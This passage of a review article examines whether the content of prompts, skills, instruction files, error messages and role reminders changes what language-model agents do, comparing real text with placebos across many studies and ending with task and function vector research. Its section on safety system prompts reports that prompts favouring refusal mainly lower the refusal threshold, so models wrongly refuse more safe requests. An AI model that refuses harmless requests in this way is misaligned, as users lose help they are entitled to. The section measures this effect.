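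| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skill | Retrieved skills | Placebo | Invented conventions, no skill or placebo | With the right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 0% | 99% |

On the ordinary tasks, neither the retrieved skills nor the placebo helped any model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with both. Sha and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra text, since both had similar effects. But the search used only skill titles, so it may often have returned irrelevant skills. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about skills that match the task.

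With the invented conventions, the content effect was between 72 and 100 points. The researchers had made the tasks impossible to solve by guessing, so a large effect was almost inevitable if the models could read and apply the rule. The result shows that they could, but it does not show how often the skills developers use contain information that models cannot guess.

Another 18 tasks, based on real skills from the researchers' library, required details of particular research studies, such as the dose of a reagent. The four models again solved none of the tasks with no skill or with the placebo, but solved between 61% and 78% with the right skill. The keyword search failed on every task, although the library contained the answers. It returned skills such as a guide to the machine-learning framework TensorFlow.

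Sha and colleagues conclude that a skill helps only if the task requires knowledge the model lacks, the library contains that knowledge and the search finds it. Giampieri's rules about a project's own conventions helped because they also supplied knowledge the model lacked. These conditions could account for much of the disagreement between the earlier benchmarks, since the average gain would depend on how many tasks meet them.

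### Error messages and the two-gate rule

When a program fails a test, a coding tool often sends it back to the model with a description of the error. The model might then do better because the description helps it find the fault, or only because the request to try again is well organised. İşcan tested these explanations mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model from 2024, using 40 programming tasks that were difficult for it. The model had four attempts at each task in each condition, and a task counted as "unlocked" if any attempt passed the public tests.

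| Information in the repair prompt | Tasks unlocked |
|---|---|
| Real error information | 10 |
| Same layout, with the error information removed | 12 |
| Error information from a different task | 8 |
| Baseline, with the repair system's updating switched off | 7 |

İşcan fixed a rule with two gates before the experiment. If U is the number of tasks unlocked, the error information gets credit only if it passes both:

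- signal gate: U(real) − U(baseline) ≥ 3
- content gate: U(real) − U(placebo) ≥ 5, for each placebo

The real information narrowly passed the signal gate, with a lead of three tasks over the baseline. It failed the content gate because it unlocked two fewer tasks than one placebo and only two more than the other. Under İşcan's rule, this pattern counts as an effect of form, not content. But that lead over the baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so it isn't clear that the real information helped at all.

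In a second experiment, İşcan put the error information into the model's weights by training a small add-on with 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failed programs with their errors. İşcan then trained another add-on after shuffling the pairings. The model unlocked eight tasks with the add-on trained on correct pairings, ten with the one trained on shuffled pairings, and eight with no add-on.

The content gate requires a difference of five tasks out of 40, or 12.5 percentage points, which is demanding for such a small experiment. A real but smaller benefit would usually miss that threshold and be mistaken for an effect of form.

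The signal gate can also hide an effect of content, because it tests whether adding the text is worthwhile overall. In Yang and Fan's study, Qwen3-Coder did 1.2 points better with the matching skill than with the irrelevant one, but worse than with no skill. Even if that 1.2-point benefit were real, the skill would fail the signal gate. The rule is therefore better suited to deciding whether to use a text than to deciding whether a model responds to its content.

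The result may also not generalize to larger models, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to use an error message that a larger model could use. The code models in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, which include GPT-5.3 Codex, responded to the content of a diagnosis, so İşcan's finding probably doesn't extend to current coding agents.

### Reminders of an agent's role

The studies of skills and error messages measured task success, whereas *FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance, using agents that traded in a simulated market for 200 days. The system prompt gave each agent an aggressive, cautious or balanced persona. In one condition, each day's market report ended with a short reminder of the agent's mandate. In the placebo condition, a legal notice of similar length replaced the reminder. The notice stated, among other things, that the simulation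 was for research only.

The researchers compared these conditions in Claude Sonnet 4.6, running five simulations per persona in a market with no clear trend. A small language model read the reasons the agent wrote for its trades and estimated the probability that they came from the intended persona. The probability averaged 66.5% with the system prompt alone, 62.7% with the placebo and 87.3% with the reminder. The presence effect was about −4 percentage points and the content effect about +25.

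The agent's explanations are an imperfect measure of compliance, because an agent could score well by merely repeating the reminders' vivid language, such as "CHASE THE BIG WINS". The trades are a better test. The researchers gave each persona a target share of cash, and the table shows how far the agent was from this target on average, in percentage points.

| Persona | Target share of cash | System prompt only | With placebo | With reminder |
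|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 20% | 18.8 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Cautious | 100% | 90.3 | 95.0 | 73.0 |
| Balanced | 50% | 40.9 | 45.4 | 39.4 |

The placebo moved the agent slightly further from every target. The reminder had larger effects on two personas, bringing the cautious agent closer to its target and taking the aggressive agent further away. The aggressive reminder told the agent to buy when prices rose, sell when the trend broke and not hesitate. The agent complied by trading frequently in a flat market, which was a reasonable way to follow the reminder even though it moved the agent away from the researchers' target.

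Averaged across the three personas, placebo and reminder did not differ significantly (p = 0.72), because the opposite effects cancelled out. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the reminder's content made no difference.

Stating the target explicitly worked much better than repeating a vague mandate. Even with reminders, the cautious agent was 73 points from its target. Its mandate was to protect its capital and avoid unnecessary risks, with no instruction to hold only cash. In another test, the researchers replaced the persona's description with two sentences that included the target, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash met the cautious target exactly, with or without reminders.

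### Length without meaning

Meaningless text can have a strong effect when one model argues against another's answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B. One model argued for a different answer from another model's, and the researchers added either the first model's private reasoning or other text to its argument.

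| Text added to the argument | How often the other model adopted the new answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The model's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

With padding as the placebo, the presence effect is 16 points and the content effect is 3.5 points. This is much closer to what context priming predicts than any of the results for skills, possibly because models treat a long argument as a sign of a strong case, whereas extra text in a programming task gives no such signal and may only distract. The result also concerns how often a model changes its answer rather than how well it solves a problem.

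When the placebo is another model's reasoning, the result reverses. The presence effect is about −14 points and the content effect about +33, although the conditions with the real reasoning and with no reasoning are unchanged. The other model's reasoning probably contradicted the argument in many cases, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Such reasoning is therefore a poor neutral placebo, but the drop shows that the models were not responding only to length.

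### What each placebo leaves in

Even a text about office supplies has content of its own, so an experiment measures the difference between the effects of two contents:

measured content effect = effect of the real content − effect of the content left in the placebo

If the placebo contains useful advice, the measured effect is too small. If it misleads the model, the measured effect is too large.

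| Placebo | What it leaves in | Likely error in the content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant skill from the same field | Length, layout and possibly good general advice | Too small if the advice helps |
| Guide to an unrelated subject | Length, layout and instructions that don't apply | Too large if these distract the model |
| Real information paired with the wrong task | Length, layout, vocabulary and plausible but wrong details | Too large if the model acts on them |
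| Same layout with the relevant information removed | The task and the structure of the request | Too small if the structure itself conveys something useful |
| Padding or random tokens | Length alone | Too large if layout or framing also has an effect |

"Shuffled" can refer to very different placebos. Zhang and colleagues shuffled only the order of their rules, which tests format. İşcan shuffled the errors among tasks, so each piece of information was kept but was wrong for its new task. Equal performance with real and shuffled text is much stronger evidence against an effect of content in İşcan's study than in Zhang's.

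A placebo can also leave out too much. In a pilot, İşcan's stripped prompt omitted the programming task as well as the error information. The real prompt would have easily outperformed this placebo, but only because it told the model what program to write. İşcan noticed the fault and restored the task before the main experiment.

A placebo may differ from the real text in framing as well as content. Safder and colleagues matched the length and position of their reminders, but compared urgent commands, partly in capitals, with a bland legal notice. Some of the difference in the agent's language could therefore come from tone. A closer match would be an equally urgent reminder about something unrelated to trading, or the mandate of a different persona.

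Using two placebos with opposite faults gives a more reliable answer than using one. A stripped prompt tends to make the content effect look too small because some useful advice is left in it, while a prompt with another task's information tends to make the effect look too large because its details are misleading. If an instruction clearly beats both, neither fault can easily explain its advantage. In İşcan's study, real error information unlocked fewer tasks than the stripped prompt but more than the prompt with another task's information, so even the direction of the content effect remains uncertain.

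## Whether models do what standing instructions say

The placebo studies mostly measured task success, but people also write standing instructions to get work done in a particular way. A developer who writes "install packages with uv" wants the agent to use uv even if another installer would work. An instruction's content affects this kind of compliance much more than it affects task success.

### Instruction files in real projects

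In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, researchers from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai tested four agents on 438 Python programming tasks. They took 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from popular projects without instruction files, and built the other 138 from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. They ran each agent without a file, with a file generated by the command the agent's maker recommends, and, on the 138 new tasks, with the developers' own file. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

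| Agent and model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

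Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points. The generated files lowered it by about 2 points on the new tasks and half a point on SWE-bench Lite. None of these differences was significant. The success rate was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Since both conditions included a file, this difference suggests that the files' content had some effect, but it would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons the researchers made.

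Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents also took two to four more steps per task. So the files changed what the agents did, even though the agents solved no more tasks.

### Named tools, tests and overviews

The researchers traced these changes by recording which tools each agent used. The clearest result was for uv, a tool that installs Python packages and runs a project's code. Agents used it 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it, and less than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the averages were 2.5 and less than 0.05.

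When agents use a tool more often because a file names it, they are responding directly to the file's content. A file with the same headings and tone but no mention of uv might make an agent more careful, but it would give the agent no reason to choose uv over another installer. These averages may exaggerate the effect because they compare different projects. Developers who mention uv have probably set up their project to use it, and an agent could discover this from other files. Comparing the same tasks with and without a file avoids this problem, and agents still used uv and project-specific tools more often when they had a file.

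Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched the code more and read more files. Context priming predicts this extra care, but many of the files also include instructions for running tests. The researchers removed one section at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the section on testing lowered the average cost of a task from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite. Both drops were significant, while success did not change significantly. Removing the overview of the code did not lower the cost significantly on either set. So at least part of the extra work came from the files' content on testing. Length is a less likely cause, because the researchers found no link between a file's length and the cost of a task.

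The overviews barely changed the number of steps agents took to reach a file they had to edit. The exception was GPT-5.1 mini, which took more steps because it searched for the instruction file and read it repeatedly, even though the software had already put the file in its context.

The researchers suspected that the generated files mostly repeated documentation the agents could read anyway. To test this, they deleted each project's documentation and ran three of the agents again. The text of the generated files was unchanged, but it was now the only source of that information. The generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

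### Room for an instruction to help

This last result suggests a pattern that other studies can test: content has the most effect where it tells a model something it would not otherwise know or do. Part of the pattern is arithmetic. If a model already does what an instruction asks in a share q of tasks before anyone gives it the instruction, then:

greatest possible gain in compliance = 1 − q

An instruction to do what a model already does 95% of the time can raise that rate by at most 5 points. But if the pattern holds, room for improvement is not enough for an instruction to help. If an agent fails because it can't work out a difficult algorithm, a list of project conventions should not help, however often the agent fails.

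*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, from July 2026, supports this prediction on a small scale. It compared giving the agent no file, always including the project's instruction file in the prompt, and providing a set of topic pages that the agent could consult. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

| Agent | No file | File always in the prompt | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
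| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The agents failed nearly half the time, so they had room to improve, but neither way of supplying information made a measurable difference. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. According to its own simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point gain and would need 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point gain. Which tasks are informative also depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent while the other always passed or always failed.

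Inspection showed that attempts failing only a few tests did so because of mistakes in design or coding, not because the agent lacked facts about the project. For example, one task required a program to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent's code only retried after a request had failed. In repeated runs of two such tasks, the instruction file never turned a failure into a success. On the login task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without the file, one with it, and none with the topic pages.

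The file did seem to change behaviour where it gave a specific warning. In one project, the warning was that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times when the same text was on a page it could consult. Its attempts also took about 24% less time. Codex's running time did not change. The finding is exploratory because it came from a later search through the results and rests on four or five tasks. Still, general encouragement to be careful is unlikely to explain it, since a more careful agent would have reason to run more tests, as the agents in the ETH Zurich experiment did, and Claude Code ran fewer.

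### Conventions of a single project

If an agent fails because it lacks information, an instruction should help much more. Giampieri created this situation on purpose by building a project around its own conventions. The table breaks down Claude Haiku 4.5's 55-point gain from the rules and skills that the tool Cortex wrote over four independent runs.

| Convention | No rules or skills | With Cortex's rules and skills |
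|---|---|---|
| Record every change that users can see in the changelog | 0% | 97% |
| Keep money in whole cents and use the project's own functions for rates | 26% | 79% |
| Register and document each new exporter, and add a sample of its output | 2% | 52% |
| Read the time only through the project's clock module | 55% | 82% |
| None (ordinary bugs) | 100% | 99% |

The rules and skills made the agent much more likely to follow conventions but barely changed how often it passed the tests. Without them, 361 attempts at the convention tasks failed, 341 of which passed the tests and failed only because they broke a convention. With them, 108 attempts failed, 86 for that reason alone. If Giampieri had counted only the tests, the agent would have scored about 96% without the rules and skills and 95% with them, which would have suggested that they didn't help.

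The project's contribution guide states all four conventions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it in only 0.5% of its attempts without rules. How much an instruction adds therefore depends on what the model looks up as well as what it learned in training.

Without the rules and skills, Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the convention tasks. Adding the rules and skills from one run raised Sonnet's pass rate from 88.9% to 94.4% and Haiku's from 20.8% to 87.5%. This closed half of Sonnet's gap to a perfect score and about 84% of Haiku's.

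It isn't clear how Claude Sonnet 5 knew the conventions. It could have inferred them from the existing code. In 67 of its 168 attempts without rules, it also printed the text of a missing rule or skill from the project's version history, but it did no better in those attempts than in the others.

These gains are larger than most developers should expect, because Giampieri redesigned the tasks before the experiment until Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the conventions. On structlog, an established open-source project, the agent passed the tests and style checks on the first attempt in seven of eight sessions, and Cortex wrote nothing.

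### Loaded rules and listed skills

An instruction can't help if it never reaches the model's context. Claude Code adds a rule automatically when the agent reads a file the rule covers, but the agent has to choose to open a skill.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely chose to open a skill. Claude Code listed some skills on every turn, and the agent opened none of these in 198 attempts, which came from Cortex's tests of which rules and skills to keep and from a separate check of Cortex's judgement. In a later test, the agent opened skills of this kind in 46 of 1,263 cases. It more often opened skills that appeared only when it was working on relevant files, doing so in 28 of 66 attempts. Of the 18 items that Cortex kept, 16 were rules.

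How an instruction is delivered can greatly affect whether an agent follows it. In one run, Cortex tied the checklist for new exporters, the parts of the program that output data in different formats, to the exporters' folder as a skill, and the agent passed 70% of the exporter tasks. Giampieri then removed the tie, so that Claude Code listed the skill on every turn. The agent never opened it and failed every exporter task. Giampieri also wrote skills by hand about the changelog and the clock. The agent opened them in none of 90 attempts, and its results on those conventions were the same as without any help.

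In a placebo test of the same checklist, Giampieri kept the skill's description but replaced the guide with neutral filler. The agent opened the filler in 16 of 18 attempts but passed only two (11%), and in both of those it had also printed the original checklist from the version history. For this skill, nearly all the benefit came from the guide's content.

Keeping text in the prompt at all times is a simpler way to deliver it. The agent passed 76.4% of the convention tasks with the whole contribution guide added to CLAUDE.md and 87.5% with Cortex's rules and skills, but the difference could be due to chance. Experiments that put a skill's full guide in the prompt measure its effect once the model has it, which may be much larger than its effect in ordinary use.

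### Arbitrary rules and a renamed command

Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently work out most of the conventions in Giampieri's project. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that are hard to work out because they are largely arbitrary. Its 160 tasks involve using computer programs or controlling a simulated robot. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting point but a different rule. In one task, the agent rewrites customers' notifications, and the three rules are to capitalise every word, only the first letter, or every letter except the first. An agent that follows its own habits can satisfy at most one version. Because only the content of the rule changes, the versions act as controls for one another.

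The researchers gave three models 37 of the computer tasks with and without the written rule.

| Model | No rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% |

The few successes without the rule were lucky guesses. For example, all three models kept the newer value when they merged conflicting records, which happened to match the rule. None of the models completed a robot task without the rule. The experiment had no placebo, but other text could not have told the agents which letters to capitalise, so the gain must come from content, as with SkillCenter's invented conventions.

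Models' own preferences also affected how well they followed these rules. In the number puzzle 2048, they succeeded far more often with rules that matched common aims of the game, such as a high score, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When the researchers showed the rules in videos, GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks under the three versions, but it solved only 37.8% of the tasks under every version. Testing only one version would therefore overstate how reliably the model does what a user asks.

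A model can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Before each task, Liu and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the rule in the video. For the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of these questions correctly but completed only 19.6% of the tasks. In one attempt, it identified the order for loading four coloured blocks and started with the correct one, but gave up when it couldn't get the block to settle in place.

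Models also need new information when a software command is renamed. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, replaced its command `huggingface-cli` with `hf`. In a task from *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to repair a script that used the old command. Without a skill explaining the change, the agent kept `huggingface-cli` for every operation, even though the task said that the script relied on an outdated tool. With the skill, it used `hf` throughout. This is a single example, but a general priming effect is unlikely to explain new behaviour that matches the skill so exactly.

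The same researchers generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and tested 19 combinations of agent and model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each result out of 100 for completing the task and for following the skill's instructions.

| Model | Following instructions, without skill | With skill | Completing the task, without skill | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
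| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |

Some of the gain in following instructions comes from the study's design. The researchers drew the criteria from the skills, so an agent without the skill could lose points for not making choices it hadn't been told about. They also told the agent that the relevant skill was available. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. The differences between models are more informative, because new information helps only if the model acts on it. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at about the same level, but Kimi gained 11 points and Claude gained 37.

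The effect also depended on the kind of content in the skill. Skills for processing media files, which tend to specify exact steps and formats, raised the instruction-following score by 38.1 points on average. Skills for testing and code quality, which mostly give general principles, raised it by 16.7. Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that knowledge that fits into a definite workflow makes the best skill. Models probably know the general principles already, which would also explain the smaller gain.

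### Length, order and conflicts

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a 1,650-session factorial experiment, which varied several factors in combination. It found no statistically significant effect of an instruction file's length, its order or conflicts between its instructions on how well agents followed instructions. The result on length agrees with the ETH Zurich researchers' finding that longer files were no better or worse for task success.

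The result of the 1,650-session experiment is harder to reconcile with Laddha and colleagues' finding that order strongly affects which of two incompatible instructions a model follows, but the two studies measure different things. If an agent obeys the earlier instruction instead of the later one, a score that averages over both may not change. A file can also grow longer through explanation without adding rules, so its length doesn't measure the number of rules, and Eliav found that models rarely satisfy every rule once there are dozens. None of the experiment's three factors replaces a relevant instruction with an irrelevant one, so the experiment can't show whether content matters.

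Some instructions fail even when they are short and clear. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a rule that set one to five minutes as the normal estimate for quick mechanical work, because agents kept predicting hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated just as much with the rule as without it. The test had only three runs per condition, but it is a useful exception because the rule gave the model new information and the estimates had plenty of room to improve.

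Automatic checks don't depend on the model following its instructions. In another of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to update a count in the documentation, and a program that inspected each commit caught the error every time. The same paper reports that a system called ContextCov raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written instructions into automatic checks.

### System prompts that move a threshold

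Compliance is harder to assess when an instruction asks for good judgement. A developer may want a system prompt to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. If the chatbot then refuses more dangerous requests, it may have become better at telling the two apart, or it may just be refusing more requests of every kind.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory. Suppose that every request looks dangerous to some degree, and the model refuses when this degree passes a threshold. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that it refuses and F the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

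- discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

The researchers wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail and in three wordings each. A vague prompt might only include an instruction to prioritise safety. An explicit one listed conditions, such as declining a request that could enable physical harm. The most detailed prompts added a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. The researchers tested 13 models. For this analysis, the ten open models answered 850 requests per prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to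 30 because of the cost.

The criterion averaged 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. It also fell as prompts became more detailed, from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with those that added a default. Discriminability hardly changed with detail, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. It varied a little between priorities, from 2.25 for prompts that stressed evidence to 2.46 for those that favoured answering, but it varied far more between models.

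The rows below show the effect of a lower threshold, calculated by working backwards through the formulas. The first two use the averages for the answering and refusing prompts, with discriminability held at 2.4. The third is a hypothetical model with higher discriminability.

| Case | c | d′ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt favours answering | 0.553 | 2.4 | 74% | 4.0% |
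| Prompt favours refusing | 0.302 | 2.4 | 82% | 6.7% |
| Better judgement | 0.553 | 3.0 | 83% | 2.0% |

The refusing prompt and better judgement stop about the same share of unsafe requests. But the prompt also makes the model wrongly refuse more safe requests, while better judgement makes it refuse fewer safe requests and answer fewer unsafe ones. An evaluation that used only unsafe requests would not show this difference.

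A shift in the threshold is still a response to content, because the developer has specified which error to prefer and the model has partly complied. Models also asked for clarification more often when the prompt favoured it (47.4% of replies) than under the other prompts (32.3%). The prompts mostly did not improve the models' ability to recognise danger. A request alone doesn't show how cautious the developer wants the model to be, so a prompt that states this gives the model new information, whereas a reminder that physical harm is dangerous probably doesn't.

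The measurements of these replies are rough. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, sorted the replies into categories without seeing the requests, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies. The analysis also counts asking for clarification as a failure to refuse. If a prompt makes a model ask about a suspicious request it would otherwise have refused, the model's measured discriminability falls, even if it recognises the danger just as well. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore describe their result as a measure of how well refusals separate the requests, which may differ from how well the model itself can tell them apart.

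## Evidence from inside the models, and theories of prompting

One theory treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. The theory explains why random labels can do little harm and why new information can matter so much. Researchers have also looked for the mechanism directly, by recording the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt and then changing some of them.

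### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text that models learn from. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model predicts the next word better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the examples lead the model to infer the hidden pattern, or latent task, that they share. For a list of separate tasks, the formula is:

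p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt), where the sum runs over all tasks

The first factor is the probability of the output given a particular task, and the second is the probability of that task given the prompt. The model need not contain an explicit list of tasks. The claim is only that it predicts as if it had done this calculation.

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews that each end in "positive" or "negative". Before it sees any labels, it gives a 1% probability to ordinary sentiment labelling, one in a million to reversed labelling, and the rest to other kinds of text. Labels are right 90% of the time in ordinary labelling and wrong 90% of the time in reversed labelling. In other text, each of the two words has a 1% chance of appearing where the label would be. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the labels under that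 possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Labels in the prompt | Ordinary labelling | Reversed labelling | Chance of the right label next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Four right | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| Two right, two wrong | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| Four wrong | 60% | 39% | 58% |
| Eight wrong | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Mixed labels do almost no harm here, because the right and wrong ones cancel out while all four still make other kinds of text very unlikely. If the labels are consistently wrong, reversed labelling eventually becomes the most probable rule. The theory can also account for small models that never adopt a reversed rule, by giving reversed labelling a lower starting probability. This is weak support, because one could choose that probability to fit almost any result.

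The same calculation shows why a prompt's content matters when it has to supply new information. A coding agent hardly needs an instruction file to recognise a programming task. Suppose the agent starts with a 5% probability that a project installs packages with uv. A file of general advice is about as likely in a project that uses uv as in one that doesn't, so the probability stays at about 5%. If a file that names uv is 100 times as likely in a project that uses uv as in one that doesn't, the probability rises to 84%. Context priming then describes the special case in which a prompt's only useful information is the kind of task.

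Xie and colleagues prove that the right task wins under certain conditions. After n examples, the probability of the prompt under a wrong task, relative to the right one, is:

exp(n × r), where r is the average log ratio per example

If r is negative, this ratio shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. r is negative when each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography would rarely make. An odd separator can add to the mismatch, so layout can interfere with the inference. But the proof assumes that no separator is much more likely under one task than another. It also assumes that the right task is among those in the training data, so it doesn't cover a wholly new rule.

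The researchers tested the theory on an artificial language in which a hidden concept governed each document. Small networks trained on it learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. This ability depended on the hidden concepts. Real training text is much messier, though the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later versions of the theory that relax some of its assumptions.

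### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model infers a task, the result should be somewhere in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for it with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They saved the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer, then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks and seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models, this kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. With neither the examples nor the saved state, accuracy was 10–20%.

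The saved state, or task vector, could override the examples in a prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of present-tense verbs turned into the past tense, but inserted the vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it did the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads:

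1. They gave the model prompts with correct examples and recorded each head's average output for a task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.
4. They added together the average outputs of the most influential heads. The sum is the function vector.

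They used the vector by adding it to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | Question alone | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
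| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The model had answered all these questions correctly with ten intact examples, so shuffling the answers hurt performance far more here than random labels did in most of Min and colleagues' classification tasks. However, choosing questions this way exaggerates the loss.

The vectors also worked in layouts other than the one that produced them. In 20 other layouts, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy on bare questions from 6.2% to 40.0%. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without it.

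Which task vector a model forms depends on what the examples contain, although a compact signal that switches a model into a way of working resembles context priming. For instance, the vector formed from antonym examples makes the model produce antonyms, and the one formed from examples of capitals makes it produce capitals. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. Both 2023 studies used short tasks that the models could already do, so they don't show how a model represents a page of unfamiliar rules.

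### Instructions and examples inside the model

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals define the same task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions with examples in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They adapted Todd and colleagues' method and applied it to about 50 simple tasks, using Llama and OLMo 2 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%.

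The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. Of the 20 most influential heads for each, seven overlapped in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

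To find the attention heads that respond to instructions, Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of placebo: random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. All were about as probable to the model as the real instruction. Unlike a Wikipedia passage, an instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task to do. The three placebos led to similar sets of heads, but the set from other tasks' instructions differed most. The researchers suggest that this difference could help separate heads that respond to the presence of an instruction from heads that respond to its content, but they did not test this.

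Instruction vectors worked much better after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 2, they improved after training on sample answers and again after training on people's preferences. Vectors from post-trained models also worked in three of the base models (the versions before post-training). These base models could evidently use the vectors but had difficulty forming them from an instruction.

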